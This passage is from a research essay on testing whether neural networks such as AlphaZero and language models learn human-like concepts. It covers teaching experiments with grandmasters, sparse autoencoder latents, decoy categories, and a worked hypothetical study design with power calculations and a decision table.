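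| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If eight rises, three ties and two falls add up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is then a little under three standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement. The direction of the changes alone is weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

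It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers controlled for this when they taught the concepts to a weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more after studying positions that illustrated a concept than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. They describe no such control for the grandmasters. Comparing the grandmasters with a second group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions would show how much of the improvement was specific to the concepts.

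The study also wasn't designed to find concepts that people can't learn. The researchers discarded 97.6% of their candidate directions when they checked whether another network could learn them, and then 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough, which left fewer than 2%. Many of the discarded directions were probably familiar ideas or patterns that applied to a single position, but any concept that was unusually hard to teach would have been discarded too. To test the hypothesis severely, researchers would have to sample from all the directions that matter to AlphaZero's play and then try to teach those.

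One of the failures shows how hard this kind of result is to interpret. An earlier version of the paper by Schut and colleagues describes a concept that involves gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers conclude that the grandmaster probably hadn't learned the concept, and suggest that teaching it may take more examples. They may be right, but if a defender can always ask for more examples, no failure will ever count against shared concepts. Testers therefore have to fix the number of examples beforehand, perhaps at twice what players need to learn an unfamiliar human idea of similar difficulty.

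The scoring could also miss successful learning. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. A player can understand a concept but disagree about when to apply it, so a better test would ask players both to identify the concept and to choose a move.

### Decoys that match as well as human concepts

A tie between human concepts and decoys can mean two different things. If latents match only 5% of each, the method may be unable to find any concepts, and researchers should check the positive control. If latents match 80% of each, the method is clearly finding something, but the network's features are not specific to human categories.

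How much a tie counts against the hypothesis also depends on the decoys. Random mixtures of fruits and tools are easy to beat, so a network that matched them as well as it matched "fruit" would be very strange by human standards. A tie with decoys that follow real patterns in the text is less damaging, because it could mean that the network has learned our categories along with many others that we don't use.

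Defenders could say that a large dictionary contains a latent to match almost any category. Researchers can test this objection by limiting the number of latents and by comparing the damage from removing different ones. They would remove the latents that match human concepts, then those that match decoys, with the two groups equal in frequency and strength. If removing the first group did much more damage, the network would be relying on human categories, and the equal match rates would be misleading. If the damage was the same, the defenders' objection would fail.

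A defender might instead claim that the decoys are good concepts that people happen not to have. Teaching them to people would test this, but even a success would weaken the hypothesis that people and the network have largely the same concepts, because it would show that the network has many useful categories that people lack.

### Missing concepts in models that behave as if they had them

If a model used a concept correctly in everything it did, yet contained nothing that corresponds to it, this would be evidence that something other than the human concept produces the behaviour. But failing to find a concept does not show that it is absent. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, for instance, had no latents for many of the London boroughs that the model could list.

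Researchers may also be looking at the wrong level. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in speech research. Scientists had long suspected that the brain divides speech into segments. To understand how, they found it useful to ignore the wiring of individual circuits and study rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons. Similarly, a concept that no single latent represents could be present in the way many latents change together.

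AlphaZero might be a real case of this. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations at many points in its training. One concept was "threats", as calculated by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The probes predicted threats better as AlphaZero improved, but then worse as it became stronger still. AlphaZero deals with threats very well, so it seems to behave as if it had the concept while matching the human version less closely.

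However, Stockfish's formula only approximates what players mean by a threat, and AlphaZero may have learned a better one. The two programs also use their evaluations differently. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, while AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to predict the rest. McGrath and colleagues think this difference explains some of the largest errors in their probe for Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, Black's queen could be recaptured.

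Researchers could decide between these explanations by asking strong players to rate the threats in several hundred positions. If late versions of AlphaZero predict the players' ratings better than early versions, the network has refined a human concept that Stockfish captures badly, but if they predict the ratings worse, AlphaZero has probably moved away from the human concept. The evidence for a move away would be stronger if researchers also found what the network uses instead and showed that removing it ruins the network's handling of threats.

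### Interpretability that falls as models improve

If people can interpret 80% of a weak model's features, weighted by their effect on the loss, but only 40% of a strong model's, the strong model has probably moved away from human concepts. Colin and colleagues compared six image models, too few to establish such a trend, and didn't weight features this way.

Some defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis expect the opposite trend, with powerful systems sharing more abstractions with each other than weak ones do. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post that criticises the hypothesis, one of them argues that narrow or weak systems use only some of the natural abstractions, and that fully general ones need nearly all of them. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew.

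If the share of features that match human concepts falls as models get larger, the SAE could still be the cause, because an SAE of fixed size may describe a larger model less completely. Researchers should compare models at the same loss recovered and report how much of each model's performance the SAE misses. Comparing saved versions of one model from different points in training would also help, since its architecture and size stay the same.

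Defenders of shared concepts could reply that strong models may discover good concepts before people do. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and we may likewise lack concepts that a powerful AI system would use. Teaching people the model's features would help test this. Suppose that as models improve, the share of important features that people recognise immediately falls from 80% to 40%, but the share they can learn stays at 90%. The better models would then be using more concepts that are new to us but that we can still understand. If the learnable share also fell to 40%, defenders would have to explain why better models use categories that people can't grasp.

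### Conditions that could make the hypothesis trivial

If a tool has passed a positive control but then fails to find a human concept in a model, a defender of shared concepts who blames the tool should say what it missed and how a better tool would find it.

Other replies add conditions to the hypothesis, and *Abstractions are not Natural* describes several. If one system has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, a defender can say that systems need similar senses to share the concept "blue". Someone who has never seen a laptop can't be expected to have the concept, so the systems also need similar surroundings. They may need similar limits on memory, because a system with unlimited memory could record what to do in every situation and never generalise. They may even need similar goals.

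The post illustrates the last point with a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One system gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer edge white and the middle black. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". Their concepts would then differ even though both systems perceive the same world in the same way.

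With enough of these conditions, the hypothesis reduces to the claim that identical systems will have identical concepts, which the post calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis". The defender in the comments agrees that the systems need mostly the same environment, but says that they don't need similar goals or constraints. The defender calls a failure to converge across different goals or constraints "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

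This makes the hypothesis testable, with one remaining loophole. The defender also requires that the systems' tasks reward general-purpose abilities and that the systems acquire them. The grid game is too narrow to meet this condition. Unless researchers agree beforehand on what counts as general, a defender could dismiss any system with unfamiliar concepts as too narrow. Researchers could prevent this by registering a set of unrelated tasks and a minimum score on each. Any system that reached those scores would count as general, whatever its features were.

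### People who have never seen snow

In a discussion of his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth considers a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator whose members have no concept of snow because they have never seen any. This doesn't show that snow is an unnatural category, and we would expect them to recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere cold. A defender of shared concepts can likewise say that people who don't recognise a network's feature just haven't encountered the right examples yet.

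The argument is reasonable, but it changes the claim from "networks have our concepts" to "people could learn the networks' concepts". *Abstractions are not Natural* shows how weak the second claim can be. Honeybees dance to indicate where flowers are, and people came to understand these dances only after years of deliberate study. If that counts as sharing a concept with bees, almost any pattern that scientists can describe would count as shared.

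Wentworth points out that people can work out what someone else means by a word from relatively few examples, provided they already have the concept. Very fast learning therefore suggests that a person already had the concept, while slow but successful learning suggests that they acquired a new one. Researchers can measure and compare people's learning curves for familiar human concepts, unfamiliar human concepts and network features.

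The snow argument also depends on Wentworth's view that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, which researchers could test. On this view, a mind may use the concept of a tree or do without it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts. Goals and experience determine which concepts a mind picks from the available set, but not what the set contains. A commenter objected that small changes in a system's goals, senses or training should produce small changes in its concepts.

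Researchers could test Wentworth's claim by training many networks with slightly different data and goals, then comparing where the boundary of "tree" falls in each. Some might include bamboo, palms or large shrubs. If he is right, the boundaries should fall into a few groups with clear gaps between them. If they are spread evenly across the range, that would count against his claim, even if people could learn every resulting concept.

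### Useful concepts and unique ones

Another commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes two claims. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that simple summaries are enough to make good predictions about complicated systems. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that there is also only one natural set of these summaries for a given subject. Only the unique version gives us reason to expect an AI system to use the same concepts we do.

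Human navigation is a good argument for the weaker version. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia followed their progress by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the island was an emergency refuge. The traditional navigators found bird's-eye maps equally puzzling. Both methods work, and the people who use them have the same kind of brain and sail the same kind of sea. Wentworth could reply that both groups chose from one larger set of natural concepts, but two good navigators can still have mostly different concepts.

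Someone who defends only the claim that networks learn useful concepts has abandoned the shared-concept hypothesis, because that claim is compatible with networks whose categories are nearly all unfamiliar. The commenter has a different reason for optimism, which is that an AI system that learns enough useful concepts may learn ours among them, and researchers could search for the ones they need. This argument requires only that most human concepts have a matching feature. It would not count against the argument if human concepts and decoys both had matches 80% of the time, but it would if capable models reliably lacked human concepts.

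### Copying and convergence

Evidence for shared concepts can also mislead, because a language model may have copied our categories from human writing, and an image model may have copied them from the English captions it was trained on. To predict the caption "a dog chasing a ball", the image model has to divide the picture into the things that English speakers name.

If a language model passes every test described here, its concepts are like ours, which supports human-compatibility for that model. Passing is much weaker evidence that different kinds of learner would converge on the same concepts independently. Testing ten language models instead of one adds little evidence of such convergence, because all ten learned from much the same writing.

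Language models can copy human concepts from their training data. If one still relied mostly on features that people can't learn, that would be strong evidence against both convergence and the claim that language models share our concepts. Unfamiliar concepts in a system trained without human data would also count against convergence, but they would be little evidence of whether language models share our concepts, because that system had no opportunity to copy them.

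### Networks trained without human data

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it couldn't copy from human games. McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation formula and 116 others they had programmed themselves. For many of these concepts, probes did badly on the raw board position and on the untrained network, but improved sharply after the network had trained for about 32,000 steps. Probes trained on random labels learned nothing. The piece values implied by the network's evaluations also became much like those in chess books, with a queen worth far more than a pawn.

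This is some of the best evidence for convergence, because copying can't explain it and the untrained network doesn't reproduce it. But the test's only decoys were random labels, which are very easy to beat. The researchers also chose the concepts, took the test positions from human games, and mostly measured whether concepts were decodable. When they searched the later layers for patterns without a list of concepts, they couldn't explain most of what they found.

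Schut and colleagues found signs of unfamiliar concepts in the same system. They ran thousands of positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, or about 5% fewer. The count only roughly indicates the number of concepts, and it compares two sets of games, not the concepts of people and AlphaZero. Still, the two studies together suggest that a self-taught system can learn many human concepts and some others.

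Networks trained in the same way can also differ from each other. McGrath and colleagues found that, after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening, two training runs of AlphaZero gave about 90% probability to one reply, while two others gave nearly as much to a different one. The networks may have had the same concepts despite preferring different moves. Still, researchers can conclude little from differences between a network and people until they know how much two networks differ. If two networks share 70% of their important features with each other and 65% with people, people are almost as close to each network as the other network is. If the networks share only 20% with people, researchers need to explain the difference.

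Chess is also a limited test because people invented it. Its rules may suit human ways of thinking, and its concepts have had centuries to develop. Scientific data would avoid this problem, but people still collect them with human-made instruments.

A cleaner test would use randomly generated games. A program could generate the rules and keep the games that take some skill to play. Networks would learn each game by playing against themselves, while people who had never seen the networks learned it separately and wrote down the concepts they found useful. Researchers would add decoy concepts and fix the rule for what counts as a match before looking inside the networks. Neither side could have copied from the other, and both would have had the same rules and goal. If people and networks played equally well but their concepts matched no better than the decoys, a defender of convergence could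 no longer explain the mismatch by different surroundings or goals. The defender could still object that a single game is too narrow, so the researchers would need to repeat the test on many games, including some whose goal changes each time they are played.

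## A complete test worked through with numbers

The following example study is hypothetical, and all its results are invented. It tests whether the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, divides up language in largely the same way as people do.

### Four groups of latents

The researchers rate 880 latents from three sources, in four groups of 220:

- Trained, at random: latents drawn at random from ordinary SAEs on the trained network.
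- Trained, by effect: latents from the same SAEs, drawn in proportion to their effect on the loss.
- Re-randomised: latents drawn at random from SAEs on copies of the network that keep the trained embeddings but have random weights everywhere else.
- Frozen decoder: latents drawn at random from SAEs on the trained network whose directions are random and never change.

The researchers use the two trained groups for different purposes, so they never pool them. They use the first to estimate how recognisable the typical latent is, and they compare only this group with the baselines. A random network has no counterpart to the second group because, as Heap and colleagues point out, its loss is very poor whatever happens to its activations.

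The average score of the "by effect" group estimates loss-weighted interpretability without further weighting, because a latent with twice the effect is twice as likely to be in the group. If removing a latent lowers the loss, the researchers still draw it with probability proportional to the size of its effect, but they subtract its score from the total and one from the count.

The researchers keep drawing latents until each group has 220 that respond to at least four different words, so that single-word latents don't inflate the random network's scores. They report the share of single-word latents separately.

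They train three SAEs for each source, from different starting points, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual run. Three more for the positive control bring the total to 12. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE, so 12 would take about 144 hours. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder reconstructed better when its random directions followed the spread of the real activations (an FVE of 0.57 instead of 0.43), so they use that stronger baseline in this study.

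### How many latents to rate

The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in intruder accuracy between two groups, using a test at the 5% level. They assume that latents' accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.25. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number needed in each group:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) ÷ δ²

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25² + 0.25²) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 200

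The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Miller's full formula has an extra term for comparing two models that answer the same questions, but it is zero here because the groups contain different latents.

Showing that two groups are equivalent takes slightly more. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, expresses the margin as a share of the standard deviation, so Δ = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 0.28:

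n = 2 × (z_α + z_β/2)² ÷ Δ²

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.28² ≈ 219

The data now have to rule out a difference of 7 points in either direction, and the 1.645 comes from using a one-sided test for each. Even if the groups are identical, chance can make either test fail, so the formula splits the 20% risk of failure into two risks of 10%, which gives 1.282.

This calculation assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If it were 2 points, it would be only 5 points from the nearer equivalence bound. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) provides a formula that gives about 310 latents per group in that case.

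The assumed standard deviation may also be too low. Judging by the shares of high and low scores in Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, it could be about 0.33. The study would then need about 350 latents per group to detect a difference and 380 to show equivalence. The researchers should measure the spread in a pilot before settling on 220.

### More latents or more judgements

Each latent gets ten judgements. To see whether more would help, the researchers can use a formula from Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, which was written for experiments on people:

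σ_s = √(σ_b² + σ_w² ÷ k)

Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the latents' measured accuracies, σ_b is the standard deviation of their true accuracies, σ_w is the noise in a single judgement, and k is the number of judgements per latent. If accuracy averages 65%, σ_s is 0.25 and k is 10, then σ_b is about 0.21 and σ_w is about 0.43.

Doubling the judgements to 20 per latent would cut the standard error of a group's average by only 8%, while doubling the number of latents would cut it by 29%. Even unlimited judgements would cut it by only 16%, because the researchers would then know exactly how recognisable these 220 latents are but would still have to generalise to the tens of thousands they didn't draw.

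With 2,200 judgements per group, the options are:

| Latents per group | Judgements per latent | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 40 | 11.8 points |
| 110 | 20 | 8.7 points |
| 220 | 10 | 6.7 points |
| 440 | 5 | 5.4 points |

Colin and colleagues also favoured breadth after a pilot with 80 neurons, in which random subsets of 60 gave almost the same average as all 80. That comparison somewhat overstates the case for breadth, because any 60 of the 80 neurons are bound to resemble the full set. Baker and colleagues found that extra trials were often worthwhile in psychology and neuroscience, but adding people to a study is harder than adding latents.

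By this reasoning, one judgement for each of 2,200 latents would be better still. The study uses ten per latent because the researchers also need to know which latents people fail to recognise, so that they can try to teach those latents. Ten judgements also allow one question from each tenth of a latent's activation range.

The unit of analysis must be the latent, not the individual judgement. Treating 2,200 judgements as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 points for a group's average, when the correct figure is 1.7. Miller found standard errors wrong by up to a factor of three in ordinary language-model tests with several related questions about the same text. Software such as *evalci* (2026) makes the correction.

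### The order of work

1. Register. After a pilot on another layer, the researchers register the network, the layer, the sampling rules, the concept list, the analysis code and the decision table.
2. Build the units. They train the SAEs and record where each latent is active in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. They leave out latents that are active on fewer than one token in a million, which may not have enough examples, and report how many there were. Then they draw the four groups.
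3. Hide the source. Someone outside the team gives every latent a random code and puts all the questions into the same format, with passages from the same pool of text.
4. Collect intruder judgements. Each of 400 outside raters answers 30 questions: 22 about latents from all four groups, four that measure the chance level and four with obvious answers. No rater sees the same latent twice.
5. Teach the hardest latents. The researchers take up to 60 latents from the "by effect" group on which accuracy was below 40%, and add 20 specialist human concepts, such as terms from geology. New raters spend 20 minutes studying 40 examples of one item, then answer ten new questions about it.
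6. Run the concept list, with its decoys and positive control.
7. Unblind and analyse. The analyst settles all exclusions while the groups are still called A, B, C and D. Each rater guesses whether one latent came from a trained or a random network, and only then does the outsider reveal the codes.

The highlighted words in the intruder activate a different latent, because random highlighting could give it away. In the chance-level questions, the other four passages each activate a different latent too, so nothing connects them and accuracy should be 20%.

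The teaching stage needs a comparison group. The researchers chose these latents for their low scores, and some of those scores were low by chance, so accuracy would rise on new questions even without teaching. Untaught raters therefore answer the same questions, and the gain from teaching is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### The concept list and its control

The list has 1,000 human categories from a dictionary, each with 20 member words, and 1,000 decoys of the same size and frequency. The decoys are the harder kind, built from words with similar neighbours. Five raters try to spot an intruder in each candidate decoy, and the researchers keep only those where most raters fail.

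A program finds all these words in ordinary text, and a language model removes those used in another sense, such as "Apple" the company. For each category, the researchers choose the latent that performs best on half of the text. The category has a match if that latent's F1 is at least 0.5 on the other half.

For the positive control, the researchers train a copy of Gemma to use 100 invented word categories, each with its own set of three made-up endings. The copy sees each word with only two of its endings and then has to supply the third, which it can do reliably only by treating the words as a group. Once it gets 95% of the missing endings right, they train SAEs on the copy and check whether the SAE latents match the invented categories better than decoys. In the pilot the gap was 40 points, so the registration requires a gap of at least 30 points in the main study and sets a margin of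 10 points for human concepts.

The whole study needs about 32,000 judgements:

| Task | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Intruder questions, 880 latents × 10 | 8,800 |
| Chance-level questions | 1,600 |
| Questions with obvious answers | 1,600 |
| Teaching, 80 items × 50 taught and 50 untaught | 8,000 |
| Checking 2,000 candidate decoys × 5 | 10,000 |
| Checking a sample of word senses | 2,000 |
| Guessing the source | 400 |
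| Total | 32,400 |

Colin and colleagues paid about $16 an hour, and about 14% of their participants failed the quality checks. At those rates, the researchers would have to recruit about 470 people to get 400 for the main task, and the judgements would cost roughly $6,000 in total.

### The decision table

The researchers go down this table and stop at the first row that applies. The loss-weighted score is the average intruder accuracy of the "by effect" group, rescaled so that guessing scores 0%.

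| Row | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the positive control, invented categories beat decoys by less than 30 points | No conclusion |
| 2 | The 90% interval for human concepts minus decoys is entirely below 10 points | Counts against shared concepts |
| 3 | The 90% interval for the loss-weighted score is entirely below 50%, and teaching adds at least 20 points for specialist concepts but less than half as much for latents | Counts against shared concepts |
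| 4 | The interval for human concepts minus decoys is entirely above 10 points, the interval for the loss-weighted score is entirely above 50%, and the trained network beats the re-randomised one (95% interval above zero) | Supports shared concepts |
| 5 | Anything else | No conclusion |

A tie with the re-randomised network means the test can't support the hypothesis, but the tie isn't evidence against the hypothesis. The frozen decoder has no row because it tests the SAE, not the network.

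### Three invented results

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control, gap in points | 41 | 8 | 43 |
| Human concepts with a match | 58% | 12% | 46% |
| Decoys with a match | 21% | 10% | 43% |
| Difference (90% interval) | 37 (34 to 40) | 2 (0 to 4) | 3 (−1 to 7) |
| Intruder accuracy, trained at random | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Intruder accuracy, re-randomised | 58% | 65% | 55% |
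| Difference (95% interval) | 13 (8 to 18) | 1 (−4 to 6) | 9 (4 to 14) |
| Intruder accuracy, frozen decoder | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Loss-weighted score (90% interval) | 68% (64 to 71) | 53% (49 to 56) | 35% (32 to 38) |
| Gain from teaching latents, in points | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Gain from teaching specialist concepts, in points | 38 | 36 | 42 |

Result A supports shared concepts, because the control passes and all three conditions in row 4 hold. The frozen decoder scores 2 points below the ordinary SAE, and the 90% interval for the difference (−2 to 6) is within the 7-point margin. Learning the directions therefore made little difference to what people could recognise, but that doesn't weaken a conclusion about the network.

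The researchers can't draw a conclusion about shared concepts from Result B, because the test missed most of the invented categories, which the copy of Gemma was using correctly. Without this control, the result would look like strong evidence against shared concepts, since human concepts barely beat decoys and the trained network is statistically equivalent to a random one. The researchers should repair the method, perhaps with a larger dictionary, and register a new test with new concepts.

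Result C counts against shared concepts. The method can find categories, but in the network it finds decoys almost as often as human concepts. Row 3 alone supports the same conclusion, because people don't recognise most of what the network relies on and hardly improve with teaching, though the same teaching works well for geology. The typical latent is still fairly recognisable, at 64%, which is 9 points above the random network, so a study that compared only those two figures would have reported a success.

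### Choices that critics would dispute

The margins are partly arbitrary. To show equivalence in intruder accuracy, the study would need 429 latents per group with a margin of 5 points, but only 108 with a margin of 10 points. When theory doesn't supply a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that a study has the resources to detect. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, which reports recordings from individual brain cells, set its margins this way. The drawback is that smaller studies get wider margins. With 100 latents per group, the margin here would be about 10 points.

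The margin on the concept list matters more for the verdict. If it were 5 points instead of 10, Result C would no longer meet row 2, because its interval extends to 7. The verdict would then depend entirely on row 3, and therefore on the teaching.

A defender of shared concepts could say that 20 minutes is too short, and that a useful feature of a language model may be harder to learn than a term from geology. A critic could say that people who need any teaching didn't already have the concept, so a low loss-weighted score should count against the hypothesis even when the teaching works. Under the registered table, a low score with successful teaching gives no conclusion unless row 2 applies.

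The weighting rule is open to challenge because some latents are active in almost every passage. If a latent is active on 10% of tokens, scattered at random, only about 3% of 32-token passages don't contain it, so intruders are hard to find. Colin and colleagues excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches. Doing the same here could remove some of the latents with the largest effects on the loss. Suppose such latents account for 20% of the total effect and the rest score 60%. The overall score is then 48% if nobody could recognise the excluded latents and 68% if everybody could, and the 50% threshold lies between the two. The researchers should state in the registration which figure decides the verdict, and publish both.

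Critics could also object to measuring each latent's effect by removing it alone, to leaving out single-word latents, or to the F1 threshold of 0.5. The researchers can't satisfy every critic, but they can ask a defender and a critic of the hypothesis to each propose thresholds before the registration. If Result C counts against shared concepts under both sets, neither side can blame the verdict on the researchers' choice of thresholds.
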